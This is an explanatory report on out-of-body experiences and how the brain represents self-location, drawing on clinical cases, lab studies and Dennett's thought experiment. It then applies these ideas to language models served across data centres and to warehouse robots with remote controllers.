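Other surveys suggest that OBEs do not always include a view from outside the body either. Terhune found in *The incidence and determinants of visual phenomenology during out-of-body experiences* that only 70 per cent of people who had had an OBE reported any visual content. In Braithwaite's survey, only a third saw their body from a different perspective, so the strict definition of an OBE would exclude the other two thirds.

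The surveys do not establish that felt location is the core of an OBE, even though it remains when the second body, the view and the sight of one's own body are all missing. They selected people by asking whether they had felt outside their bodies. Anyone whose viewpoint moved while they still felt located in their body should have answered no, so the surveys could hardly have found felt location to be optional.

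The percentages are also less reliable than the existence of such reports. Green worked from accounts that people chose to send her, and people with striking experiences are probably more likely to write. People may also misremember, adding a view or a body that fits the story or forgetting one that seemed unimportant. Answers also depend on how questions are worded. Greyson and colleagues cite research suggesting that half of those who endorse anomalous beliefs on questionnaires do not understand what they are endorsing. That research was about beliefs, not experiences, but a yes to "Have you ever left your body?" could be just as unclear.

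Green's figure of 80 per cent is good evidence that bodiless OBEs are not rare, but it does not reliably show that they outnumber other OBEs four to one. Interviewing people immediately after an OBE, as in the sleep laboratory, could give better figures, though volunteers who practise lucid dreaming may not have typical OBEs.

### Can people see from where they seem to be?

If the displaced viewpoint in an OBE worked like an eye, a person could use it to learn something their body's senses could not detect. Marina Weiler and her colleagues at the University of Virginia tested this in a study published in *Explore* in 2026.

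The researchers recruited 21 people who were practised at having OBEs. Each participant spent 60 to 90 minutes in one room, wearing electrodes, while the researchers waited in a second room with the door closed. Starr (2026) describes the precautions in *Experiment Tested Out-of-Body Experiences. Two Reported Seeing Things Scientists Can't Explain*. A laptop in a third room, seven metres down the hallway, displayed one picture chosen at random from a pool of 100. The researcher who started the program turned the screen towards the wall and left before the picture appeared, and nobody learned which picture it was until the analysis months later. To see it, a participant would have needed a view from between the screen and the wall, so a view from the ceiling would not have been enough.

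Ten of the 21 reported an OBE and 13 described a target, according to the university's announcement, *Trial Testing Out-of-Body Experiences Produces Unexpected Twist* (Barney, 2026). Eight of the 13 had felt outside their bodies, and the other five had seen something on a kind of inner screen. An AI system then compared each description with descriptions of all 100 pictures and ranked the pictures by how well they matched. When the researchers gave it accurate descriptions as a check, it identified the right picture with little difficulty.

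No participant identified the picture. The correct one ranked between 16th and 92nd, and the results overall were no better than guessing. Even the best result was unimpressive, because 13 random rankings would place a correct picture in the top 15 at least once about 88 per cent of the time.

The study was too small to rule out an occasional success. Even if each of the eight people who felt outside their bodies had had a 31 per cent chance of identifying the picture, all eight would have failed about one time in 20. But the study counts strongly against the idea that practised experiencers can reliably go to another room and look around. The result is more convincing because it came from Weiler's department, which investigates phenomena that challenge conventional views of consciousness and had no obvious reason to want a failure.

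People therefore seem to experience a displaced viewpoint without getting information from that location. As in the Geneva woman's case, the brain could construct the view from what the person already knows, hears and feels. The view may even be accurate if it shows the person's own bedroom, which they know well. Only details that the person could not have known or guessed would suggest that information had come from the displaced location.

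#### Two descriptions of the researchers

Two participants described things they apparently could not see. Participant 7 said that one researcher was sitting on the left at a computer while the other sat further back in a corner, reading a book. Participant 13 described one researcher on the right taking notes and one on the left at the computer. The session records confirmed both descriptions, and Starr adds that neither arrangement was the researchers' usual one.

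That last detail is less impressive than it sounds. Its value as evidence depends on how likely an outsider would be to imagine it. Most people asked to picture two researchers during an experiment would put one of them at a computer, though the book is a less obvious guess. It matters little how often the researchers had sat that way, because the participants were not guessing from a record of earlier sessions.

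Nobody had planned to collect descriptions of the researchers, so there is no proper way to calculate the odds of a correct description by chance. If ten participants had each described one of five equally likely arrangements, two would have been right by luck on average. Correct descriptions are also easier to notice and remember than wrong or vague ones. The investigators say that the two reports cannot count as evidence for OBEs, and VICE points out that the reports were not tested statistically.

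Similar stories have circulated for decades. Robert Monroe, who was well known for his out-of-body experiences, failed to identify a hidden target but described a technician's husband who was standing outside the room. The researcher noted that Monroe might have overheard him during a break. In a 1968 study, a woman known as Miss Z supposedly read out a hidden five-digit number. The chance of guessing it was one in 100,000, so the dispute is over whether she could have learned the number in some ordinary way. *From laboratory targets to experiential authenticity* describes the laboratory results on these claims as mixed.

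Weiler's team suggests that memorable or emotionally engaging targets may be easier to perceive than pictures on a laptop, and that a researcher behind the closed door could wear something colourful. This would be a fair test if a computer chose the clothing, seats and activities at random before each session and every participant had to describe them. Judges who did not know the right answers could then score all the descriptions.

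## What the cases show about where a subject is

In the trial with hidden pictures, nobody who felt outside their body saw the target from there. If people in an OBE are not at the ceiling, their experience of being there is false. Some writers conclude that the brain represents where a person is and that this representation can be wrong. Others go further and conclude that the TPJ is the part of the brain that produces it. The evidence is much stronger for the first conclusion than for the second.

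### From a false location to a represented one

Call the place where the person seems to be L. The argument then has four steps:

1. In an OBE, the person experiences themselves as being at L.
2. Their body, brain and sense organs are all somewhere else.
3. So the place where people experience themselves as being is not fixed by where their body, brain and sense organs are.
4. So the brain represents the person's location, and it can represent it wrongly.

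The Geneva woman is the clearest example of felt location changing without the body moving. Her body, brain and eyes stayed on the bed while her felt location moved to the ceiling and back within seconds. The body still affects felt location, because the brain depends on signals from the skin, muscles and inner ear to produce it.

#### Imagery and later reconstruction

One objection is that people imagine the scene, or piece it together afterwards, and never experience themselves as being at L. Much of the material for this objection comes from the psychologist Susan Blackmore, whose *Are Out-of-Body Experiences Evidence for Survival?* (1983) describes how the evidence for famous cases proved unreliable when examined. A Mr Wilmot claimed that his wife had visited his cabin on an Atlantic steamship in 1863, and that he and his roommate had both seen her. But the case was written up only in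 1889, when the roommate was dead, and Mrs Wilmot's own account briefly mentions a "dream". A Canadian architect described houses he had seen in Fulham during an OBE, and said that an English colleague had confirmed the details. Blackmore checked and found no houses there that remotely fitted his description.

These failures concern what was really at the distant place. If someone says they flew over St Paul's, Blackmore believes they had that experience, but she doesn't believe that anything flew there. The first step of the argument depends only on the experience having occurred.

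Memory and suggestion can also distort the experience, as in the OBE Blackmore had as a student in 1970. In her 1983 account, she had a second body at the ceiling, joined to the first by a silver cord, and she wondered whether she had seen the cord because she expected to. Her essay *Explaining out-of-body experiences* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2016) adds that her friend Kevin had asked her during the experience whether she had a silver cord. His question could have led her to see one. But he had first asked only where she was, and she had answered aloud, "I'm on the ceiling." Her felt location is therefore better supported than the cord, although we have only her memory of the conversation.

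Misremembering is much less of a concern in the electrical stimulation cases, because the Geneva woman described her experience almost at once and the tinnitus patient described his soon after each scan.

The worry about imagery needs a different answer. In *Accounting for out-of-body experiences* (1984), Blackmore proposed that an OBE results when the mind tries to keep a workable "model of reality" without enough sensory information. In *A psychological theory of the out-of-body experience* (2009), she explains that this model normally combines perception with an image of the body, and that it seems real because it is the most stable and coherent model the person has. If it weakens, a scene built from memory and imagination can replace it, and people often remember scenes from above.

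She tested some of the theory's predictions. People who had experienced OBEs found it easier than others to switch viewpoints in imagination, and they more often recalled their dreams as if watching from outside. They were no more likely to recall real events that way. This links OBEs with a talent for imagery but does not show which comes first.

Blackmore holds that the imagined scene replaces the ordinary one and seems real. A person in that state does experience themselves as being at L, so her theory explains how the experience comes about without refuting the argument. It would refute the first step only if the person merely pictured the room from the ceiling, as someone might picture last night's dinner from across the table. Merely picturing a scene would also not explain the experience of the tinnitus patient, whose viewpoint never moved. Blackmore welcomes the stimulation results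 as evidence that the usual model can weaken and let another viewpoint take over.

#### Could something really be at L?

People who believe in souls can reject the second step. Blackmore admits in her essay that a believer could say that stimulating the TPJ releases the soul. The stimulation cases alone can't rule this out. She objects that whatever left the body would have to see and then send what it saw back to the brain. She cites W. A. H. Rushton's point that anything that sees must absorb light, and so should itself be visible.

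What people see during out-of-body experiences often doesn't match the view from any real place, which is a problem for writers who reply that only a point of view leaves the body. In *Out-of-Body Experiences as the Origin of the Concept of a "Soul"* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger mentions a patient with seizures who saw his body dressed in the clothes he was wearing, but always with combed hair, even when he knew that his hair was uncombed. The paper also retells the case of a 29-year-old woman who had a convulsion at work. She felt that she was floating below the ceiling, and heard her boss tell someone to punch out her timecard. If she did hear this, she heard it through the ears of her body on the floor.

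Camera experiments test the second step differently, because the volunteer's view really comes from somewhere else. In a 2007 study by Henrik Ehrsson, which Aspell and colleagues describe, volunteers watched their own backs through cameras placed behind them. An experimenter stroked each volunteer's chest with one stick, out of view, while moving a second stick just below the cameras. The volunteers felt they were where the cameras were. One could say that their eyes had, in effect, moved to L and their self-location had followed.

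But in Bigna Lenggenhager and her colleagues' back-stroking illusion, the camera was also behind the volunteers, and they shifted forwards, away from it. The main difference was where they saw the stroking. Aspell and her co-authors cite a suggestion by Meyer that this matters more to felt location than where the view comes from. The comparison is imperfect, because Lenggenhager used the walking test, whereas Ehrsson used a questionnaire and measured sweating when a hammer swung towards the camera. Still, the position of the camera can't be the whole explanation. An OBE involves no camera, so the second step is easier to defend there.

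#### Represented does not mean illusory

The fourth step adds that the brain *represents* location, which implies that the brain can be right or wrong about location. The current acted on the Geneva woman's brain, not her surroundings, so the brain is the obvious place to look for what changed. The word "represents" is more controversial. Blackmore notes that some theories of perception reject inner models and treat seeing as something a person does. Such a theory would describe the Geneva woman's state differently but would still have to explain how she could be wrong about where she was.

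The brain may also represent location when people are right about it. The Geneva woman felt herself return to the bed when the current stopped, and the simplest explanation is that one process produced both the false location and the true one. Metzinger makes the same point with the passenger who thinks their train is leaving when the next one pulls out. The view through the window fits either train moving, and the passenger expects to depart, so the brain settles on the wrong interpretation and adds a bodily feeling of acceleration to match. Metzinger calls this a very rudimentary OBE, which seems too generous, since the passenger feels their body moving with them. But it does show an ordinary brain producing a false bodily feeling to fit its interpretation of the scene.

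These cases don't show that feeling located in one's body is an illusion. The blog Conscious Entities' *Archive for November, 2009* (2009) asks whether Metzinger is right to call such perceptions illusions, or whether they are illusions only when they are wrong, and compares them with a camera tricked into producing a false picture. The comparison is a good one because most photographs are accurate even though cameras can be fooled, and most people who feel that they are in bed are in bed. Blackmore calls the ordinary sense of being a unified self inside one's body a "useful illusion", but the fact that the brain constructs an experience is no reason to think it false.

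### From a disturbance to a normal function

The argument about the TPJ is that disturbing it produces OBEs, and self-location is wrong in an OBE, so the TPJ's normal function is to work out self-location. The title of Blanke and Arzy's paper describes OBEs as "disturbed self-processing" at the TPJ, which assumes that conclusion.

The cases don't establish that the TPJ works out where the subject is, because it might only pass signals to the area that does. Similarly, foil around the antenna of a car's satellite navigation system can make the dot on the map drift, even though the receiver calculates the position.

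In *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, Blanke and Metzinger (2009) draw a helpful distinction between a thing itself and the conditions it needs or usually depends on, although they apply it to the control of one's actions and not to the TPJ. The burning of a match, for example, is distinct from both the oxygen it needs and the hand that usually strikes the match, which a machine could replace.

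The TPJ could resemble the oxygen, the hand or the burning. If it resembles the oxygen, it is necessary for normal self-location, but something else produces that self-location. If it resembles the hand, it is one of several places where a disturbance can set off an OBE, which would fit the patient whose OBE began with a current in the anterior insula. The argument's conclusion follows only if the TPJ resembles the burning.

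More cases of the same kind would not decide between the three possibilities. Blackmore's essay describes a ten-year-old boy who had an OBE during a recorded seizure in hospital, in which he flew up to the ceiling and looked down at his mother. The recording pointed to the right temporal lobe, and a scan found a lesion in the right angular gyrus. His case strengthens the link between the TPJ and OBEs, but we would expect that link under all three possibilities.

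Blackmore recognizes that identifying the brain region is not enough, so she also draws on other research about it. She argues that the TPJ builds a constantly updated model of the body's position, because so many kinds of information meet there. This makes the TPJ a good candidate for that role, but the insula could be one for the same reason.

Better evidence would link particular TPJ activity to particular felt locations. If the TPJ represents location, its activity should differ between a patient who feels located near the ceiling and one who feels located at the foot of the bed, and moving the electrode slightly might shift the felt location in an orderly way. The tinnitus patient always felt that he was in the same place, so his case provides no evidence on this. The stroking experiment in the scanner came closer because the TPJ signal changed with felt height, but only within each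 of the experiment's two groups.

The argument that the brain represents self-location doesn't depend on the TPJ's exact role. If the TPJ turned out to be only a relay, the Geneva woman would still have felt that she was at the ceiling while she lay in bed.

### What is in the wrong place?

This report has so far used "the person" as a label for whoever has the experience, which Metzinger thinks is misleading. On his account, the brain has a *phenomenal self-model*, a conscious representation of the whole organism that includes its body and some of its mental states. People cannot recognise it as a model while they are using it, and they take its content to be themselves.

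According to Metzinger, the brain has two such models at once in a typical OBE. One is mainly visual and depicts the body on the bed. People seem to look out from the other, which contains most of the bodily feelings. They recognise the body on the bed as their own, but they identify with the second model. Metzinger mentions a marathon runner as an exception. She was still running and looking at the scenery, but she was also watching herself from above the treetops.

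On this reading, one of the brain's models has assigned a false position, and nothing has left the body. There is no further self that could be in the right or wrong place. Blackmore's essay quotes Metzinger: "Nobody ever was or had a self." He also suggests that people in many cultures got their idea of a soul from OBEs, describing the experience honestly and accurately but drawing the wrong conclusion about what had happened.

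OBEs fit the view that there is no self well, but they can't establish it. They show that a self-model can be wrong about where someone is, which leaves open whether a self exists. Metzinger's own wording in 2005 is less radical than the claim that there is no self. He tells the reader that "you" are an information-processing system, and he writes of "we, as the organisms" that have self-models, and organisms have locations.

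#### Minimal selfhood

Blanke and Metzinger ask what the simplest experience of being a self consists of. They propose three ingredients, which they claim are each necessary and together sufficient:

- self-location in space and time;
- identification with a body as a whole;
- a viewpoint, or "weak" first-person perspective.

Blanke and Metzinger leave language and control over one's actions out of their account of the basic sense of self. Volunteers in the stroking experiments are passive but can still identify with a virtual body, so Blanke and Metzinger conclude that control helps people develop a sense of self but is not part of what it is. They also set aside the rubber-hand illusion, in which people feel that a false hand is theirs, because it changes the ownership of one body part and leaves the rest of the self where it was.

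In an OBE, a person still feels that they are somebody, that they are somewhere, and that they have a viewpoint, but all three ingredients are abnormal. This shows that a person can have a self-location that is incorrect.

The proposal also has trouble with the many people who say that they had no body during an OBE and were only a point in space. If they are right, they had a location and a viewpoint but no body to identify with, so identification is not necessary. Blanke and Metzinger partly allow for this. In their box of definitions, they claim that all three ingredients are necessary, but a few lines later they suggest that one or more may not be.

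Blanke and Metzinger define self-location as a volume of space that contains the origin of the person's viewpoint. The tinnitus patient also poses a problem for this definition, because his viewpoint lay outside the place where he felt he was. They cite him as evidence that self-location and viewpoint can be in different places, but they do not change the definition. They also put him about two metres behind his body, while the case report gives 50 centimetres.

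Metzinger had taken a different view in 2005, when he thought the bodiless reports might show that selfhood doesn't require representing oneself in space, and that control over one's own attention matters more. The reports don't support this very well, because someone who feels like a point near the ceiling still has a sense of location. A better test would be someone who lost all sense of place and still felt like a self. By her own account, Blackmore expanded at the end of her OBE until space and time lost their meaning, and at that stage she was no longer a separate "me". She lost her sense of place and her sense of self together, as the 2009 proposal would predict, but this is one person's memory of a night decades earlier.

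#### A human being who is mistaken

A plainer reading is that the subject is a human being, who is wherever their body is. The Geneva woman was in bed the whole time and had a false impression of her position.

Ordinary speech supports the view that a person having an out-of-body experience is still where her body is. Blackmore said that she was on the ceiling, and she seemed to see her own mouth opening and closing below her. The speaker was sitting on the floor. If "I" refers to the speaker, her statement was false, and she could make this mistake without anyone being on the ceiling.

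People can have an out-of-body experience without believing it, so they are not always mistaken about where they are. Metzinger quotes the Swiss biochemist Waelti, who felt himself roll out of bed onto the floor and noted that his real head would have hit the bedside table. Someone who notices this during the experience may know that they are still in bed. They still seem to be somewhere else, much as a stick half in water looks bent to people who know it is straight.

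This reading is compatible with the whole argument that the brain represents location. It also explains how the brain can be wrong, since a representation of where someone is can be false only if they are somewhere else. Metzinger can agree, provided that the "someone" is the organism. He denies that there is any self besides the organism and its model, and the plainer reading doesn't need one either. The remaining dispute is whether "I" refers to the human being or seems to refer to an inner self that doesn't exist.

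#### Does any case decide between them?

None of the OBE cases distinguishes between the two readings. Both predict that the body stays in bed, that the person learns nothing by seeming to look down from the ceiling, and that stimulating the brain can change where the person reports being. If someone could reliably read hidden numbers from the ceiling, that would count against both readings.

Heautoscopy looks more promising, because the two readings seem to imply different numbers of subjects. Blanke and Metzinger suggest that when a patient identifies with two bodies, there are briefly two selves. On the plainer reading, there is one human being with a correct impression of being in one place and a false impression of being in another. Patient 2 of the Geneva series said she was at both positions at once, which sounds like one subject with two locations. If there had been two selves, each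 should have felt it was in a single place.

But her answer can't show whether there was one subject or two. She had only one mouth, so even two selves would have had to share an answer. It is also uncertain whether she had two self-locations. Even if she did, someone who thinks that subjects are human beings would still count only one subject.

The choice therefore depends on arguments about what a subject is, which the neurology doesn't supply. The cases do give reason to doubt a third answer, that people are wherever they seem to themselves to be. That answer implies that the Geneva woman really was at the ceiling for two seconds, although no part of her was there.

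### Dennett's brain in Houston

In OBE cases it is easy to say where the human being is, because the brain and the rest of the body are in the same place. Dennett's *Where Am I?* (1978) tells a story in which they are separated. The Pentagon asks Dennett to recover a warhead buried a mile under Tulsa. Its radiation harms only brain tissue, so surgeons remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat in Houston, and connect it to his body by radio. When he wakes up, he goes to look at his brain.

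He believes that his thoughts occur in his brain, so he tries to think "Here I am, in the vat, being stared at by my own eyes." He can't do it with any conviction. "Here" always seems to mean the place outside the vat where his body is sitting. He then considers three answers.

The first answer Dennett considers is that he is where his body is. He rejects this because if two people swapped brains, each would seem to go with their brain and acquire a new body. The second answer is that he is where his brain is. Oddly, this implies that if he robbed a bank in California and the state locked up only his brain, he would be in prison, even though he would consider himself free while his body could go anywhere.

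Dennett's third answer is that he is wherever his point of view is. He finds this attractive, but it makes people almost infallible about their location, and they can obviously be wrong about it. A cinema audience may shriek at a film of a roller coaster without having left their seats. Workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical hands can feel as if they are inside the sealed chamber, and can shift their point of view back at will, but Dennett thinks it extravagant to say that they move back and forth.

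Then, under Tulsa, the radio links fail one after another:

| Situation | Brain | Rest of the body | Viewpoint or felt location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | In the skull | Around it | Behind the eyes |
| Typical OBE | In bed | In bed | At the ceiling |
| Dennett looks at the vat | In the vat | Outside the vat | Outside the vat |
| Dennett under Tulsa | Houston | Tulsa | Tulsa |
| After the links fail | Houston | Tulsa, alive but out of contact | Houston, after some anxious minutes |

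A moment earlier he had been buried alive in Oklahoma, and now he seems to be disembodied in Texas, though nothing physical has travelled between the two. He jokes that he has moved at the speed of light and so proved that the soul is immaterial, but warns that this is the kind of revelation "of which we should be suspicious".

In an OBE, the viewpoint leaves while the brain and body stay together, whereas in Dennett's story the viewpoint stays with the body and the brain is elsewhere. Someone who calls the Geneva woman mistaken doesn't have to say whether she was in bed because her body was there or because her brain was. With Dennett under Tulsa, they would have to choose, and either choice has an awkward consequence. If his body fixes where he is, he is a mile underground with no brain. If his brain does, he has been in Houston all along, and his every impression of being in the tunnel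 was false, even though he could walk around it and dismantle a warhead.

Dennett also considers saying that he is in both cities, as someone can stand with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island. The more obviously true this seems to him, the less it seems to matter. This answer gives the locations of his parts, which he already knew, and he still feels there is a further question about where *he* is.

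The thought experiment has its own weakness, because nobody has lived through it and his sense of what he would feel is a guess. He also wrote the story to pull intuitions in different directions. The OBE cases support one of the story's assumptions, that a person's viewpoint need not be where their brain is, but they give no evidence about where a person would be if their brain and body really were hundreds of miles apart.

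### One brain and one body

Everyone in these studies had one brain in one body. Doctors and experimenters changed where people felt they were, but nobody separated the brain from the body, gave one brain two bodies to control, or connected one body to two brains. Even when researchers showed volunteers two virtual bodies, each volunteer's one real body kept sending signals about touch, posture and balance.

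Every subject had also lived with one body all their life. A person who feels that they are at the ceiling may expect a single location, a single view and a pair of hands because they have always had them. This affects even the claim that a sense of self doesn't require control over one's actions. Blanke and Metzinger acknowledge that early experience of controlling a body helps produce selfhood in practically all humans. The volunteers who lay still while a robot stroked them had spent years moving about. Their experiences show that people can do without control for a few minutes, but not that someone who had never controlled a body would feel that they were anywhere.

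## Systems with sensors and computation in many places

Engineers often separate parts that a human body keeps together. A warehouse robot may carry its own camera and wheels while the computer that steers it is in another city, and a chatbot's reply may come from several hundred chips. "Where is it?" can then mean four different things:

- where the system computes
- where it senses, meaning where its cameras, microphones or other inputs are
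- where it acts, meaning where its movements or outputs have their effect
- where its own model of the world places it, which is its *represented location*.

A represented location is information that a system uses as its own position, and it need not involve any experience. A satellite navigation receiver has one, but hardly anybody supposes that it feels located on the road. Self-location is an experience, which the human brain apparently produces by representing where the person is. Engineers can find out whether a machine has a represented location by examining and disturbing its software, but this does not show whether the machine experiences anything.

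| System | Computes | Senses | Acts | Represented location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a typical OBE | In bed | In bed | In bed | Near the ceiling |
| Language model in a chat | On many chips, often in a distant data centre | No sensors of its own; text arrives from the user's device | On the user's screen | Usually none |
| Robot with remote computing | In a data centre | On the robot | On the robot | The robot's estimated position |
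| Robot fleet sharing one map | In a data centre, on the robots or both | On every robot | On every robot | One for each robot |

### A language model on many chips

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many of the largest models keep most of their parameters in separate blocks called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. The experts take up too much memory for one chip. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertPlex*, explain that at each layer of the model, the system therefore sends a token's intermediate results to the chips that hold the chosen experts, collects their outputs and moves on to the next layer. One deployment of the model DeepSeek-V3 used 352 processors as a single unit, 32 for reading prompts and 320 for generating answers. Another model, Kimi-K2, ran on 128.

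DeepSeek and Google's Gemini both separate reading from generating in this way, according to *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026). The processors that read the prompt must send their stored results, known as the KV cache, to the processors that write the answer. Researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University explain in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) that present deployments keep both stages in one data centre because of the volume of this data. With a prompt of 32,000 tokens, one copy of the model MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 gigabits of cache per second. MiMo-V2-Flash, whose design needs less cache, produced less than five. For models like MiMo-V2-Flash, the researchers propose reading long prompts in one data centre and writing the answers in another.

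Even if a single reply comes from one building, the next reply in the same conversation may come from somewhere else. *HACO* (2026) lists services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others that can send requests to different regions, often depending on which have spare capacity.

Operators care where the chips are because distance causes delays and the law may require data to stay in a particular country. But the model's calculation does not depend on location, so the same parameters and text give the same next-token probabilities in Virginia and in Frankfurt, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

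An AI model can receive input from one place and act in another without representing itself as being in either. If a user uploads a photograph of a beach, the camera was at the beach, but the model need not treat the beach as its own position. Nor does it need to treat Dublin as its position when it edits a file on a server there. It may also know a lot about places, such as the route from Paris to Lyon, without treating any of them as its starting point.

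A model in a phone app is a less clear case. If the app puts the phone's coordinates into the prompt, the model can generate directions to a café 200 metres to the north, and changing the coordinates would change every direction it generates. The coordinates therefore function partly as a represented location. But they describe where the user is, and it is the user who moves by following the directions.

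#### Asking a model where it is

A language model can answer "Where are you?" fluently, with "I'm running in a data centre in Virginia" or "I don't have a physical location". Neither answer is good evidence of where the model is running, because it usually receives no signal that depends on its location. According to *HACO*, Google does not tell even the customers of its global service which region processed a request. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that where records of the region exist, they typically show where the service routed the request, not which hardware did the work.

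A model's answer about where it is must therefore come from the prompt or from training. Training text contains many statements by people about where they are, and developers also train models to answer questions about themselves. A model could learn an answer from either source without having any estimate of its own position.

The Geneva woman's reports were also only statements, but they changed when the doctors switched the current on and off. Researchers could test a language model's answers about its location in a similar way. They could send the same prompt to servers in two regions many times and compare the answers, then keep the region fixed and change a line in the prompt that names a city. If the answers changed with the named city but not with the region, the model would be repeating the text.

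A model with access to the right tools could look up its server's address and answer correctly, just as someone can read their blood group from a card without sensing their own blood.

### What is the conversation partner?

One might reply that the location of the chips doesn't settle where the thing that answers the user is, because that thing is not a piece of hardware. Two philosophers' accounts of what it is make the question of its location harder to state.

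Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, calls chatbots disembodied in the sense that, although they run on physical computers, they have no spatially confined body through which they perceive and act in a lasting, shared world. When a person says "I", the word can reasonably be taken to refer to their living body. For a chatbot, Shanahan lists several candidates: the abstract model, the running process, all the copies of the model running at once, the copy serving one user, or a single conversation with its suspended state.

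He argues that nobody has to choose a single referent for a chatbot's "I". The word must refer to something that outlasts the conversation when a chatbot says that the conversation will help it improve, but to something confined to the current conversation when it denies having said something in another window. He thinks each candidate breaks down under close examination, and he offers his descriptions of chatbot selfhood as poetic rather than literal truth.

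Shanahan's question about the "site of the self" is mostly about which thing the word "I" refers to. Someone could answer it without learning whether that thing represents itself as having a location. His account also sets aside image input, tools and memory between conversations, which many chatbots now have. A system that receives camera images and steers a robot would be more likely to represent its own location than the text-only systems he describes.

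Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the conversation partner is a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversational memory. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition of a thread as a series of hardware instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers doesn't identify the partner with hardware alone because one machine may serve many conversations at once, and one conversation may use many machines. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his example, in which successive steps might run in New York, Texas and California.

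Such a thread moves between cities only in the sense that its hardware changes, and the conversation may contain no sign of the move. The character in Dennett's story makes a similar jump, from Tulsa to Houston, but he notices a change because he loses his view of the tunnel.

Other writers dispute that the thread is one continuing thing. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the transcript and the shared model provide too thin a connection between steps. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connection is much richer, because a model processing a token draws on stored results from all the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, 64,000 such links connect the 101st token to the earlier ones (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens). They conclude that the best candidates include the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines run it. Congdon,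 by contrast, suggests that if threads exist at all, they may exist only token by token, since an operator could in principle switch models after every token.

The stored results in Beckmann and Butlin's argument are the KV cache, which engineers send from the processors that read the prompt to those that write the response. Any continuity the cache provides can therefore pass from one machine to another. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shifts requests between regions and takes account of where the cache already is, because recomputing it wastes time. But the cache holds information about the conversation, and includes information about the building where the machines are only if the conversation supplies it.

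Chalmers's claims about mental states require little, because they concern "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the belief. By that standard, in an example Congdon quotes, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment occupies a certain space. Representing one's own location requires similarly little. The vacuum cleaner does so if it uses an estimate of its position to steer, while a much more capable chatbot may not represent its location at all.

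### Two robots, three cameras and a distant controller

Suppose a warehouse has two robots, A and B, and three ceiling cameras. A controller in another city receives images from the cameras and wheel measurements from the robots. It estimates where each robot is and sends driving commands.

The map gives positions in metres east and north of one corner of the building. A is at (4, 2) and B is at (12, 6). A has to reach a shelf at (10, 2). The controller subtracts A's estimated position from the shelf's, gets (6, 0), and sends A six metres east.

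Now an engineer moves the map's origin five metres west and converts all the coordinates. A becomes (9, 2) and the shelf (15, 2), but the difference is still (6, 0). In general, if p is a robot's estimated position, t its target and c the change in coordinates, then

(t + c) − (p + c) = t − p.

Neither robot does anything differently. The map's origin is only a convention, even though every position on the map is measured from it. It could be in the car park with nothing located there, so it is not a self-location.

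Suppose the engineer instead leaves the map unchanged and adds five metres to the controller's estimate of A's east coordinate. A is still at (4, 2), but the estimate is (9, 2). The controller sends A only one metre east, so A stops at (5, 2), five metres short of the shelf. As long as the error remains, A will stop five metres west of any destination. B still reaches its destinations, although it may detour around the empty spot where the controller estimates A to be, or fail to avoid A itself.

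But A would also miss the shelf if the engineer changed the shelf's stored position. A single missed target therefore doesn't identify a represented location. The wider pattern of errors does:

| What the engineer shifts by 5 m | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Map origin, with all coordinates converted | None | None |
| A's estimated position | Misses every destination | Reaches its destinations, but may avoid the wrong spot |
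| One shelf's stored position | Misses that shelf | Misses that shelf |
| One camera's stored position | Its estimate may shift while that camera sees it | Its estimate may shift while that camera sees it |
| The controller's recorded address | None | None |

A's estimated position also affects where the system places objects that A detects. If a sensor on A detects a box three metres to the east, the controller adds three metres to A's estimated position. With the false estimate, it enters the box on the map at (12, 2) instead of (7, 2). Because the controller uses the same estimate to direct A's movements and to locate what A detects, the estimate works as "here" for A. This makes it A's represented location, even though it is stored on a computer in another city.

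The controller has two such estimates. If each robot together with its share of the software counts as a system, there are two systems, each with one represented location. If the whole arrangement counts as one system, it has two represented locations, and perhaps none that belongs to the controller itself. The controller's address may appear in a billing record, but no route depends on it. The controller isn't represented as being between the robots either, since no command or observation starts from the average of their positions, (8, 4).

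The same applies to a larger fleet. Two hundred robots could share one map, so that an obstacle found by one changes the routes of all the others. The fleet would then have one map and two hundred represented locations.

### What the human cases imply for such systems

The human cases and the warehouse support four inferences about scattered systems, each stronger for represented location than for experience.

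#### Scattered hardware does not rule out one location

Robot A has sensors on its own frame and on the ceiling, wheels on the warehouse floor and computing in another city, yet it represents itself as being in one location. The Geneva woman felt that she was somewhere other than where her body was, but her body's parts were all in one place, unlike the robot's.

If a scattered system did have experiences, nothing in the cases suggests that it would have to feel scattered. People don't feel spread over the many brain areas that help produce self-location. This is only an analogy, however, because those areas have always worked together in one head.

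#### Scattered hardware does not supply a location

A system represents its own location only if something combines its signals and uses the result as the system's position. Three security cameras that only record sense from three places but don't represent a location. Similarly, a language model running on 352 processors doesn't represent its location merely because each processor has an address.

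Immersive video might suggest that a camera's viewpoint is enough for self-location. *Bodyless Presence* (Toida, 2026) describes watching recordings through a headset that fills the field of view. The viewer can look around by turning their head but cannot walk, touch anything or see a body of their own. In one recording, the camera was attached to a basketball goalpost, which shook when a player dunked. Toida seemed to be drawn to the camera's position, yet had no sense of a body there. Something similar happened when a bull hit the camera in a film about rodeo, and when a balloon touched it at a concert.

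Toida calls this a "self-location-dominant state", in which the viewer has a clear sense of location but only a weak sense of owning a body or being able to act. The tinnitus patient felt located away from his viewpoint, whereas Toida's felt location followed a camera's viewpoint. If both descriptions are right, a person's viewpoint can influence where they feel located but does not determine it.

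The evidence comes from one person's observations of a few films, which Toida presents as a source of distinctions to test. Toida considers the objection that the viewer is merely watching from outside, as in a cinema, and replies that the shaking felt like a disturbance of the viewer's own position and not just of the picture. This is a reason to think headset video feels different, but cinema audiences also flinch, so measuring felt location in both settings would be better. Toida also acknowledges that the viewer's real body stays on the chair, where posture and balance signals keep working, so "bodyless" describes only the experience.

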